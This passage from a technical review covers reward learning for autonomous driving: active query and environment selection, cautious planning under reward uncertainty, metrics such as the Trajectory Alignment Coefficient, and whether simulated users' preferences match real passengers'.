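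*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combined the two ideas by putting each query to a simulated designer in several grid worlds. With a single environment, regret came close to zero after about 50 queries but never reached it. With batches of ten environments, one query was enough to identify the true reward. The designer still had to answer that query ten times, once per environment, so batching reduced her time about fivefold.

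### Choosing environments by regret

Kleine Buening and colleagues choose environments by expected loss instead of information. For each environment, they find the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret, the regret averaged over the belief. They then pick the environment where even this policy does worst:

maximise over environments M: minimum over policies of the Bayesian regret in M

The expert gives demonstrations in the chosen environment instead of writing a proxy reward. Choosing environments with high regret disregards uncertainty that doesn't affect behaviour. It also avoids impossible environments, because regret is low when no policy can do well.

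The example scenes show how the criteria differ. The belief is again 0.14, 0.39 and 0.46 for k = 1, 2 and 4. The ratio assumes that the true k is 2 and that scenes A to F are equally common in deployment.

| Scene | Information gain (bits) | He and Dragan's regret ratio | Lowest Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.14 | 2.7 | 0.01 |
| F | 0.36 | 2.3 | 0.75 |

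Both rules choose F, but they differ on how useful D is. A car that drew k = 1 from the belief would overtake in D and lose 3.8, so the ratio is high. A car that plans with the mean would follow instead. Following is wrong only if k is 1, and even then it loses just 0.1, so D is hardly worth showing to the designer under the regret rule.

In a maze with three goals, Kleine Buening and colleagues' method found all three after three rounds by placing obstacles so that the expert had to go somewhere new. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal. Random mazes also failed to reveal some goals, and some of these mazes had no route to any goal.

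Learned rewards were also tested in unseen versions of four continuous control tasks. Every method learned from 50 demonstrations. Returns in the table are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Task | Environments chosen by regret | Chosen at random | One fixed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
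| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |

Choosing by regret helped clearly in the maze and probably in Swimmer, where the standard error was 12. In the other two tasks, choosing at random did at least as well, and nearly all the improvement came from having several environments. Villin and colleagues later found much the same where all the environments differed. So a designer with limited time should make sure the scenes vary before working on the selection rule.

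Choosing the environment also helps with preference questions. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) searches for the environment and pair of trajectories that together have the highest information gain. Each trajectory is the best one under a different weight vector from the belief, as in the maximum regret rule. In simulation, this mostly beat random environments. In a study with 25 people, the median correlation between learned and true rewards after six questions per task was 0.97 for a tabletop robot and 0.78 for a delivery robot, compared with 0.75 and 0.57 for randomly generated trajectories in random environments. These correlations don't measure regret, and because they are calculated over a grid of feature values, they include trajectories no planner would choose. An earlier version, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), did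 test the resulting behaviour in new environments and found it better than with previous methods.

### Planning cautiously with what is left

However well the learner chooses, the designer will stop before the belief has narrowed to a single reward. The car then has to drive with the remaining uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case. They draw a set of weight vectors from the belief and pick the trajectory whose lowest reward under any of them is highest:

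maximise over ξ: minimum over sampled w of w · φ(ξ)

In the grid world, the weight on lava was unconstrained, so some sampled weight vectors penalised lava heavily and the robot went around it. A robot that optimised the proxy reward directly often drove through the lava.

This rule depends on where each feature has its zero, a subtle defect that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves point out. In scene F, the three candidate values of k give the following rewards.

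| Option in scene F | Reward if k = 1, 2, 4 | Lowest reward | Largest regret | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 8, 6, 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.93 |
| Follow | 5.5, 5, 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Stop | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 8 | 5.36 |

Following has the best worst case. But if we measure the features relative to those of overtaking, following scores −2.5, −1 and 2, overtaking scores 0 throughout, and the same rule picks overtaking, even though the passenger's preferences haven't changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average features from the training environment worked best, probably because their test environments looked much like it.

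Regret has a natural reference point, the best trajectory under each candidate reward. Minimising the largest regret, the rule that Regan and Boutilier used, selects overtaking in F wherever the reward's zero is set. This choice guards only against misjudging what the passenger wants, and overtaking may well be the bolder manoeuvre.

If the belief is right, planning with the mean weights gives the lowest expected regret, so a cautious rule that picks any other plan does worse on average. In F, overtaking instead of following cuts the largest possible loss from 2.5 to 2 but raises the expected regret by 0.18. The lava experiment could not measure how much caution raises expected regret, because its score was the share of runs that touched lava, and a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of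 gold.

In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) argue against planning only for unlikely rewards, giving the extreme example of a car that never merges onto a busy highway. Their method uses an adjustable balance between the expected return and the average return under the worst few percent of the belief about the reward. That belief can come from inverse reward design. The method can also score a policy relative to a demonstrator's. In that version, the cautious policy copies the demonstrator where the reward is uncertain and tries to do better where it is well known, as *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains.

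In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) measured how much return is lost by acting cautiously. They used three inference methods to learn beliefs about the reward from a few short demonstrations in 100 random grid worlds. For each belief, they compared the best policy for the mean reward with one that maximises the average return over the worst 10% of the belief. The table shows regret under the true reward, as a percentage of the gap between the optimal policy and a random one.

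| How the belief was computed | Regret, mean reward | Regret, cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow sampling, close to exact | 24.6 | 24.2 |
| Their faster approximation | 29.2 | 33.1 |
| An older, overconfident approximation | 122.2 | 63.3 |

Caution made no measurable difference to the true regret when the belief was nearly exact, and raised it by about four points with the faster approximation. Caution halved the regret with the older method, from worse than random to better than random. That method's 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time, so the guarantee for the mean did not apply. Caution seems most worthwhile when the belief is unreliable, as it may well be for a learner that overestimates its designer's β.

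The amount of reward lost to caution also changes during learning. Liampas tracked the regret of an ordinary planner and a cautious one as the answers came in. While the belief was still wide, the cautious robot often stayed near its starting point and collected little reward. Once the belief had narrowed, both planners' regret fell to almost zero at about the same time. Showing the designer another revealing environment therefore reduces both the risk of driving by the wrong reward and the reward lost by guarding against that risk.

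## What can be measured when the true reward is unknown?

A carmaker can't compute regret for real passengers because it doesn't know their true reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) write that they see no way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the utility function it is meant to capture, and that trusting the result blindly is unacceptable where safety is at stake. Researchers who work with real people therefore use other measures, each of which can miss errors that regret would reveal.

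### Checks that a reward can fail

Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks that partially evaluate a reward function. They tried the checks on 19 papers that train cars by reinforcement learning and studied ten of those papers in detail. The papers use hand-written rewards, but the checks apply equally to learned ones.

| Check | What can go wrong | Failures in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
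| Reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19, with 2 more arguable |
| Preference order | The reward and people disagree about which of two trajectories is better | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | A trained car collects reward in a way nobody intended | No catastrophic case |
| Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome that matters | Not counted |
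| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | Not counted |
| Trial and error | The designer tunes the reward until one learner behaves well | 8 of 8 |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the discount | 9 of 10 |

A reward that fails any of the top four checks has a definite flaw, while a failure on a lower check is only a warning. The shaping check is strict, since Knox and colleagues count even a bonus for staying near the lane centre as shaping, and Driver has such a feature.

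The preference-order check only requires people to judge which of two trajectories is better, which is much easier than scoring either one. Knox and colleagues compared a trajectory in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Almost everyone should prefer the parked car. Knox and colleagues could calculate the scores for nine reward functions, and seven of them scored the crash higher.

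The risk-tolerance check adds a successful trip. Suppose a reward gives 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a trip that ends in a crash halfway. Driving and parking are equally good when the probability p of completing the trip satisfies

10p − 100(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 0.909, or ten completed trips for every crash. If a trip is 10 km long, the reward favours driving as long as the car crashes less than once every 105 km. To demand 100,000 km between crashes, it would have to score a crash at about −100,000. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the most cautious one would accept 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine was for a racing game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.)

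A reward can fail the preference-order check without causing any regret. For example, ranking crashing and parking in the wrong order has no effect if the planner always finds a safe way through, because the car never has to choose between them. Passing the check isn't strong evidence of low regret either, because the check relies on pairs that people agree about. In scene F, passengers with k = 2 and k = 4 want different manoeuvres, so there is no consensus to show which learned reward is right.

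### Broken rules and ratings

He and Dragan faced this problem when they moved from simulated designers to 14 robotics experts. The experts spent ten minutes getting to know the features, then designed rewards for their preferred driving over four rounds, with three ways of picking scenes and three random starts, for a total of 36 designs.

In place of regret, He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules. The car should not

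- exceed the maximum speed;
- fall below the minimum speed;
- steer or accelerate uncomfortably hard;
- hit another vehicle;
- hit an obstacle;
- leave the road;
- enter the wrong lane while merging.

Each rule was tested at every time step, and the violations were added up. Choosing scenes by information gain led to the fewest violations in deployment scenes, which agrees with the regret results from the simulated designer.

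The count gives every rule the same weight. A car that brakes uncomfortably hard for three time steps to avoid a collision has three violations, while a car that hits another vehicle for one time step has one. He and Dragan point out that slamming on the brakes is justified at the sight of an accident, and that tailgating passes all seven tests. The count also ignores differences between passengers. In scene F, both overtaking and following may obey every rule, but the passenger with k = 2 loses one unit of reward if the car follows, and the passenger with k = 4 loses two units if it overtakes.

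He and Dragan also asked the experts to watch their latest design in each newly proposed scene and rate its behavior on a seven-point scale. Some of the worst-rated trajectories broke no rule. In three of the examples shown, the car narrowly avoided a collision. A developer who counted only rule violations would have missed these cases.

Ratings can reflect anything the viewer notices, but unlike regret, they also depend on how good the scene's best option is. Even a perfect car would probably get a lower rating in the crowded scene C than in scene B. People also use rating scales differently.

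In the driving study in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), participants rated each algorithm after using it, including on whether "the car drove in the way I wanted". This is close to what a carmaker wants to know, but Knox and colleagues warn that surveys rely on biased self-reports. They suggest that observing whether passengers choose the same service again may be more useful.

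### Predicting choices the learner has not seen

Another common test counts how many choices the learned reward predicts correctly among those held back from training. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) used this test with 15 licensed drivers to see whether features learned by a neural network improve on hand-written ones. Each driver answered training questions about pairs of trajectories, and the first 70 answers trained the network. The learner chose these questions based on earlier answers, so every driver saw different ones. All drivers then answered the same 75 test questions, which made their scores comparable. With 75 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so small improvements are hard to detect in one person.

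Even the true reward would not predict every choice. In scene A, following is worth 1 more than overtaking to a passenger with k = 2. Under the usual choice model, she picks following 73% of the time, so no reward can predict her choice between the two with more than 73% accuracy.

When the test combines answers from several people, their disagreements further lower the maximum achievable score. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), ten people who knew the racing game compared pairs of drives with the same task description in mind. They agreed with each other 78.54% of the time. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, agreed with them 74.14% of the time, which is close to that maximum. A reward fitted to one person could predict that person's choices more than 78.54% of the time if they are consistent.

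*DriveJudge* (2026) uses the same kind of test for driving metrics. A metric is correct on a pair of trajectories if it gives the preferred one the higher score. GPT-4 labelled the pairs, people verified the labels, and the researchers removed ambiguous cases, which left 862 pairs. Removing the ambiguous cases raises the achievable accuracy, but it may also exclude those in which passengers differ most.

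### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A plain percentage has no place for ties. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), adapts a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b, to handle them:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. If there are no ties, it equals twice the share of pairs ranked the same way, minus one.

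Scenes A to D have three options each, so there are three pairs per scene and twelve in total. The results below are for a passenger with k = 2.

| Learned k | Pairs ranked correctly | Coefficient | Mean absolute regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 0.50 | 1 |

If the passenger called overtaking and following equally good in scene A, that pair would move from Q to Y. The coefficient for k = 1 would then be 7/√(11 × 12), or 0.61.

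The coefficient is the same with k = 5 and k = 1.5. With k = 5, both errors are between stopping and overtaking, in scenes where the car correctly follows. With k = 1.5, one of the two errors involves the best option in scene A, and the car drives the wrong trajectory there.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the coefficient helps people write better rewards. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a standard task of landing a simulated craft between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. After every change of weights, all participants saw the total reward for each clip, and six also saw the coefficient.

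Muslimani and colleagues then trained agents on each participant's final reward and measured how often the agents landed on the target pad. The average success rate was 0.63 for participants who saw the coefficient and 0.20 for those who didn't. The first group also reported a workload about 30% lower.

The success rate doesn't depend on the coefficient, so this is evidence that higher agreement can lead to better behaviour, but it is weak evidence. The second group had only five people, and its mean success rate of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20 implies that one person's reward succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never did. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would roughly double it.

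Participants still adjusted their weights more than 40 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues also trained rewards directly for agreement. They replaced the coefficient with a smooth approximation, the average of

y × tanh(α × (total reward of trajectory 1 − total reward of trajectory 2))

where y is 1 if the person prefers trajectory 1 and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sharply the function responds to differences in reward. The function levels off, so a pair that the reward gets badly wrong has little effect on training. With the usual loss function, such pairs can cancel out the correct ones.

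They used this method to learn three driving styles in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing simulator.

- **Fast.** The training data consisted of 1,429 pairs of solo drives, in which the shorter lap time was always better. Cars trained on the learned reward averaged 270.7 seconds a lap, compared with 276.0 for the game's default reward and 277.7 for a reward learned with the usual loss function.
- **Aggressive.** Cars trained on this reward collided and left the track more often than cars trained on the default reward, but they did not attempt significantly more overtakes or finish higher.
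- **Timid.** These cars collided less, overtook less and finished lower than cars trained on the default reward.

For the aggressive and timid styles, the researchers ranked 118 pairs by indicators such as collisions and time off the track. They then judged the trained cars by much the same indicators, and neither step involved a passenger's own taste. The results show that the method can turn a consistent ranking into a recognisable driving style.

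### Why a good ranking can go with bad driving

Suppose a learned reward perfectly ranks 99 of the 100 possible trajectories in a scene. In the remaining one, the car drives along the hard shoulder past all the traffic, which the passenger considers the worst option. None of the training pairs included a car leaving the road, so the learned reward has no penalty for it. Because this trajectory makes excellent progress and doesn't come close to other cars, the learned reward ranks it first.

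The learned reward ranks 4,851 of the 4,950 pairs of trajectories correctly, or 98%, and its Kendall rank correlation with the true reward is 0.96. The 99 pairs it gets wrong are those that include the hard-shoulder trajectory. But the planner chooses the trajectory with the highest learned reward, which is that one, so the car drives along the hard shoulder and the range-normalised regret is 1, the maximum.

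A test with 75 random pairs has a 22% chance of leaving out the hard-shoulder trajectory. If there were 1,000 trajectories, the reward would rank 99.8% of pairs correctly, and the same test would miss the problem 86% of the time. Like the bounds on prediction error, the test relies on trajectories sampled at random, but the planner does not choose trajectories at random.

A reward can also have zero regret while ranking most pairs wrongly. For example, a reward that puts the best of the 100 trajectories first and the other 99 in reverse order gets only 2% of pairs right, and its coefficient is −0.96.

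Less extreme gaps appear in practice. Muslimani and colleagues trained rewards on human ratings of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Policies trained on these rewards earned an average of 1,011 under the task's own reward, compared with 2,540 for policies trained directly on that reward. This is a ratio regret of about 0.60. However, the raters may not have wanted exactly what the task's reward measures.

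Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use the coefficient even though they know the true reward, because training a policy for every learned reward would take too much computation in their tasks. They also consider it an advantage that the coefficient measures how a reward ranks all trajectories instead of only the top ones, but this is a drawback for a car that drives only the top-ranked trajectory.

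One method learns a reward function without running the environment. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, write a small set of reward features. The method then invents pairs of feature totals, such as a high average speed with short gaps and a lower speed with longer gaps. A labeller picks the better of each pair, and the method fits the feature weights to those choices. In one version, the labeller is a language model given a written description of the goals.

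One of the three tasks is controlling a fleet of autonomous cars on a highway. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to recover two true rewards from a description a careful person might write. The table shows the coefficient, averaged over three runs, with standard errors.

| True reward | New method | Asking a language model for the reward directly |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed of all vehicles | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.94 ± 0.01 |
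| Speed, safe gaps and gentle acceleration combined | −0.03 ± 0.14 | 0.27 ± 0.04 |

The method recovered average speed almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the combined reward. A language model that had seen the true reward's code wrote a much more detailed description, but this raised the score on the combined reward only to 0.20. The trade-offs are hard to recover, and they are also what a car has to learn about its passenger.

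Even the value of 0.95 doesn't guarantee low regret, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues computed it on 500 trajectories from policies being trained on the true reward. Behaviour that only the learned reward encourages, such as driving on the hard shoulder, may be absent from such a sample. Average speed is also a doubtful goal. In the earlier study on repairing rewards, average speed was the flawed proxy, and optimising it led cars to block an on-ramp.

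### Comparing what the car would actually drive

A better test for driving is to show people the trajectories that the planner chooses. If two learned rewards have weights w₁ and w₂, their regrets in the same scene differ by

regret of w₂ − regret of w₁ = R_w*(ξ_w₁) − R_w*(ξ_w₂)

The reward of the truly best trajectory cancels out in the difference between two learned rewards' regrets in the same scene. If a person chooses without error, her preference between the two planned trajectories therefore shows which learned reward has the lower regret in that scene, even when w* is unknown.

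*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) used this test in driving. Each participant answered 20 plain comparison questions and 20 that also asked about features, and the researchers learned one reward from each set. In each of 10 test environments, the participant then chose between two trajectories, each the best under one of the rewards. Participants could easily have caught a reward that favoured the hard shoulder, because they would have seen the car drive there.

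The choice shows only which reward is better, so both could still be poor. If both planners choose the same trajectory, the comparison gives no information. Researchers could learn more by adding a trajectory from another source, such as one the participant drove herself. If she prefers it to the planned trajectory, and the planner could have chosen it, the learned reward must have some regret in that scene. If she doesn't, there may still be a better trajectory that she hasn't seen.

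### A true reward fitted to human driving

Researchers can also build a stand-in for the true reward from recorded driving. For *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, skilled drivers completed 22 laps of a 2.4 km test track and were told to drive either comfortably or quickly. The researchers distinguished five styles and fitted a statistical model to each. Each model describes how the driver usually drives at every point on the track and how much this varies from lap to lap.

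The utility of a planned lap is the logarithm of its probability density under the driver's model. For a single speed measurement v that follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, any deviation from the mean reduces this utility by

(v − μ)² / (2σ²)

Driving 2 m/s faster than usual incurs a penalty of 2 units where σ is 1 m/s, but only 0.5 where σ is 2 m/s. The penalty for a given deviation is therefore largest where the driver is most consistent.

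The learner used four of the styles as prior knowledge, and the fifth acted as the simulated passenger. Because the passenger's utility was known, the researchers could compute regret after every question. They report simple regret, the regret of the best driving style tried so far. In the run they describe in detail, the standard method took about 60 rounds to reach the regret that the method with prior knowledge had in its first round. They note that regret could not be computed with a real passenger, who only says which of two drives was better.

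This simulated passenger is more realistic than one defined by random true weights. The planner has five weights, on acceleration, braking, cornering force and two kinds of jerk, and the human driver was not deliberately maximising any weighted sum of these. There may be no setting of the weights that reproduces the driver exactly, as with real people.

The utility measures only how closely the car's driving matches the recorded driver's. A smoother lap than the driver's own counts as a deviation, even if a passenger would enjoy it more. The simulated passenger always chooses the lap with the higher utility, so it never makes mistakes. Simple regret can't rise as more styles are tried, and it covers only the track used for learning.

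### Matching a driver's style

Studies of personalised driving often skip the reward and directly measure how closely a system's driving resembles a person's. For *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 people using a steering wheel and pedals to drive through 20 scenarios in CARLA, an urban driving simulator. Their system learns to connect how each person drives with their questionnaire answers about topics such as driving history and usual trips.

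To compute their Alignment Score, Wang and colleagues group the drivers into clusters by their recorded driving. The car then drives a set of test routes with one person's profile, and the score is the share of routes on which a classifier assigns the car to that person's cluster. Ten evaluators also rated from 1 to 10 how similar the car's driving was to the person's recorded driving. The paper reports results for four drivers, two of whom were not in the training data. The baseline is an earlier method that controls driving style with weights for speed and comfort.

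| Driver | Seen in training | Alignment Score | Baseline | Similarity rating | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.92 | 0.42 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.92 | 0.58 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| 3 | No | 0.83 | 0.25 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| 4 | No | 0.83 | 0.33 | 8.0 | 3.5 |

Each of the four scenario types had three routes, so 0.92 means 11 of 12 routes and 0.83 means 10 of 12. The results for seen and unseen drivers differ by only one route. The lead over the baseline is much larger, and the evaluators' ratings support it.

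The score is coarse because every drive in the right cluster counts as a full success. If one cluster contains everyone who tends to overtake, a car that squeezes into the gap in scene D would fit it, even if the particular driver overtakes only when there is plenty of room. A passenger with k = 2 loses most of the available reward because of that error. The evaluators could notice the error, but they were judging resemblance, and nobody asked the drivers whether they would want to be driven that way.

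The baseline comes from Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, where the user supplies weights for aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency. They measure success in two ways. The Preference Score multiplies these weights by the corresponding rewards and averages the result over the drive. Preference Alignment is the angle between the weights and the system's predicted future rewards for each objective, so it describes the system's predictions rather than its driving.

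Both measures treat the user's stated weights as the truth, however hard such weights are to state. Surmann and colleagues also don't compare the Preference Score with the best score achievable on the same route. The score is an average per time step, so a car that ends its drive by crashing halfway doesn't lose the reward it would have earned on the rest of the route. Surmann and colleagues report route completion separately, and the version with the highest Preference Score completed only 57% of its routes on average.

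## What must hold for low regret to mean that the user is satisfied?

A car with zero test regret will satisfy a real passenger only if several further assumptions hold, and each can fail without changing the measured regret.

### The features include everything the passenger cares about

In scene B there is plenty of room, so the car overtakes. For a passenger with k = 2, overtaking is worth 9 and following is worth 5. Suppose she also dislikes the lane change, which lowers the value of overtaking by 5, and the reward has no feature for lane changes. Overtaking is then worth only 4 to her, so she would rather follow. She loses 1 when the car overtakes, but the measured regret is still 0.

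In general,

full regret = measured regret − known reward her preferred trajectory gives up + missing cost it avoids

which in scene B is 0 − 4 + 5 = 1. The measured regret puts no limit on the last term. To bound it, someone has to know how much passengers could mind the thing that the reward leaves out.

A missing feature also distorts the weights the car learns for the other features. This passenger prefers following in all six scenes, A to F. Her choice in B fits no value of k, because both options are equally close to the other car, but her other five choices fit any k between 2.67 and 6. Suppose the car learns k = 4. On a single-lane road, it can follow a queue, with progress 6 and closeness 2, or stop. It stops, which gives her 2 less reward than following would, even though nobody changes lanes there.

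Passengers care about things that simple rewards omit. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) had 32 people ride along rural roads in a motion simulator. One driving style kept the car on the lane centre, where Driver's lane-keeping feature is highest. Participants felt more relaxed with a "passive" style, which accelerated gently and moved away from oncoming traffic. In dry conditions, the passive style scored 1.46 for relaxation during the ride and the lane-centre style scored 1.04, but in rain the scores were 1.19 and 1.17. A reward that ignores the weather would therefore probably overrate the passive style in rain.

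A designer can look for a missing feature by examining the choices that the model cannot explain. Under the usual choice model, a passenger who doesn't mind lane changes picks following over overtaking in scene B only 1.8% of the time, whatever her value of k, while a passenger who does mind them picks it 73% of the time. If someone picks following three times in a row, a missing feature is a much better explanation than three mistakes.

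Asking for reasons could help identify the feature. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 choices between simulated off-road trajectories, together with reasons such as safe clearance or smoothness. Adding the learned human reward to the task reward raised the success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasons. The reasons came from a predefined list, so a passenger could report that she minds lane changes only if the designers had included that reason. Similarly, the method of Merker and colleagues can recover a feature that people neglected while teaching, but only from a given set of candidates.

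### People choose the way the model assumes

Most of the learning methods assume that people pick the better option more reliably when the difference in reward is larger. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate this model of human choice has to be, and proves one discouraging and one encouraging result.

When demonstrations have continuous actions, a small error in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, in every state and under every reward, and who is most likely to take the demonstrated actions. Yet the squared error in the inferred weights is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities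 of exactly the actions in the data, and a real person is unlikely to differ from the model in this way.

The encouraging result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, making an option better must never turn someone who already prefers it against it. If she prefers chocolate to vanilla, improving the chocolate shouldn't make her choose vanilla. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average gap between real and assumed behaviour

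where c measures how strongly the condition holds. The gap is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving the gap halves the bound.

In experiments, Hong and colleagues also found that the reward error shrank as the assumed model came closer to the actual behaviour. This held for simulated people who overestimate their control over events, are short-sighted, or are still learning the task. It also held for a policy trained to imitate ten real people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity.

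However, each experiment had only one number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad. And the bound applies to the weights, not to regret. Hong and colleagues explain that they cannot bound performance in an unknown test environment because some environments amplify small errors in the reward. Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe the same obstacle in their first theorem.

*Human irrationality* (2021) gives more reason for concern. In random decision problems and a car environment, it found that wrongly applying the usual choice model to people with other biases harmed the inference far more than the particular bias did. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further away. A learner that assumes she can see both concludes that the nearby reward is not much worse than the distant one.

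Small mismatches between how users answer and how the learner assumes they answer may be harmless. In the 2020 experiments of Wilde and colleagues, the simulated users made more mistakes on close comparisons, but the maximum-regret learner still learned quickly while assuming a 15% error rate for every question.

A passenger who is new to automated cars may also still be learning what she likes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues can't guarantee in general that a reward learned from such a person is accurate, but they can bound the error if her behavior is closer to the usual choice model. The bound depends on how often she visits each state. But they point out that this model ignores the limits of human reasoning, since following it perfectly would require her to know the exact value of every option.

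### Do people judge a clip by its reward or by its regret?

The usual model assumes that people compare the reward collected within each clip, called the partial return. The regret model assumes that they compare how far the decisions in each clip fell short of the best available ones. For a single step, the shortfall is

V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

where V*(s) is the highest total reward achievable from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the highest achievable after starting with action a. The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps, and the person tends to prefer the clip with the lower sum.

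Suppose two clips show a car approaching its motorway exit.

| Clip | Reward within the clip | Best reward achievable afterwards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed and misses the exit | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Slows down and moves into the exit lane | 1 | 20 | 0 |

A person who judges clips by partial return picks the first clip 98% of the time, and a person who judges them by regret picks the second 99.8% of the time. If a learner assumes that the passenger judges by partial return when she judges by regret, it may infer that she likes slow driving.

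When both clips start in the same state and nothing depends on chance, the two models can disagree only because of what the car could still achieve after each clip ends. Experimenters can therefore remove the disagreement by ending both clips at points where the car's prospects are equal, for instance by showing whole manoeuvres.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, a third model is possible, based on the change in expected return. It adds the reward within the clip to the car's expected future reward at the end, then subtracts the expected future reward at the start. This model rates a reckless overtaking manoeuvre favourably if it happens to succeed, whereas the regret model penalises it because the decision was bad.

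In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to bring people's answers closer to a chosen preference model instead of looking for a better model. Participants learned the rewards of a delivery game on a grid, such as −1 for each move and +50 for reaching the destination, and then compared pairs of routes. The table shows whether each intervention brought their choices closer to the chosen model than a control group's.

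| Intervention | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant quantity for each route | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch to another game | 10 | Yes | No clear change |
| Reword the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

The first intervention is impractical for real passengers because it requires the true reward. The last takes almost no effort because it only changes the wording of the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Both alternatives led to learned rewards that produced near-optimal behaviour more often than the neutral question did, if the learner assumed the model that matched the question.

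Training people in the same game to choose by partial return made their choices fit that model better, but the rewards learned from those choices were worse. The wording of a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with chance events, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to lead people to choose by the change in expected return, but it moved them significantly towards choosing by regret.

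In the experiment with two games, the regret model fitted untrained people's preferences better than the usual partial-return model fitted the preferences of people trained on partial return. This is a reason to doubt the partial-return model for clips that stop mid-manoeuvre. But the experimenters had taught participants which reward to apply. A passenger has been taught no such reward, and if asked which drive reflects better decision-making, she may judge by good driving in general rather than by what she wants.

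### Simulated users want what real ones want

Some of the simulated users in Wilde and colleagues' 2020 study didn't want the car to follow the road, because their weights were drawn uniformly from all directions. In the four-feature Driver, a random direction has a 1/16 chance of matching all four signs of an ordinary driver's weights, so about 94% of the simulated users want something strange, such as driving close to other cars.

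Restricting the signs of the weights is easy and removes the most absurd simulated users, but the sizes of the weights remain arbitrary. A method that works well on average for such users might do better or worse for the narrower range of preferences that real passengers have. Even the simulated passenger in *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, which is built from recorded laps, reflects how people drive, and they may want something else when the car drives them.

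### People want to be driven the way they drive

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption with 15 people in a driving simulator. Participants first drove a 9.6-mile track. In a later session, they rode as passengers and experienced four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. Basu and colleagues did not tell them that one of the styles was theirs, and disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing the steering. They scored how defensive each style was from features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed at intersections.

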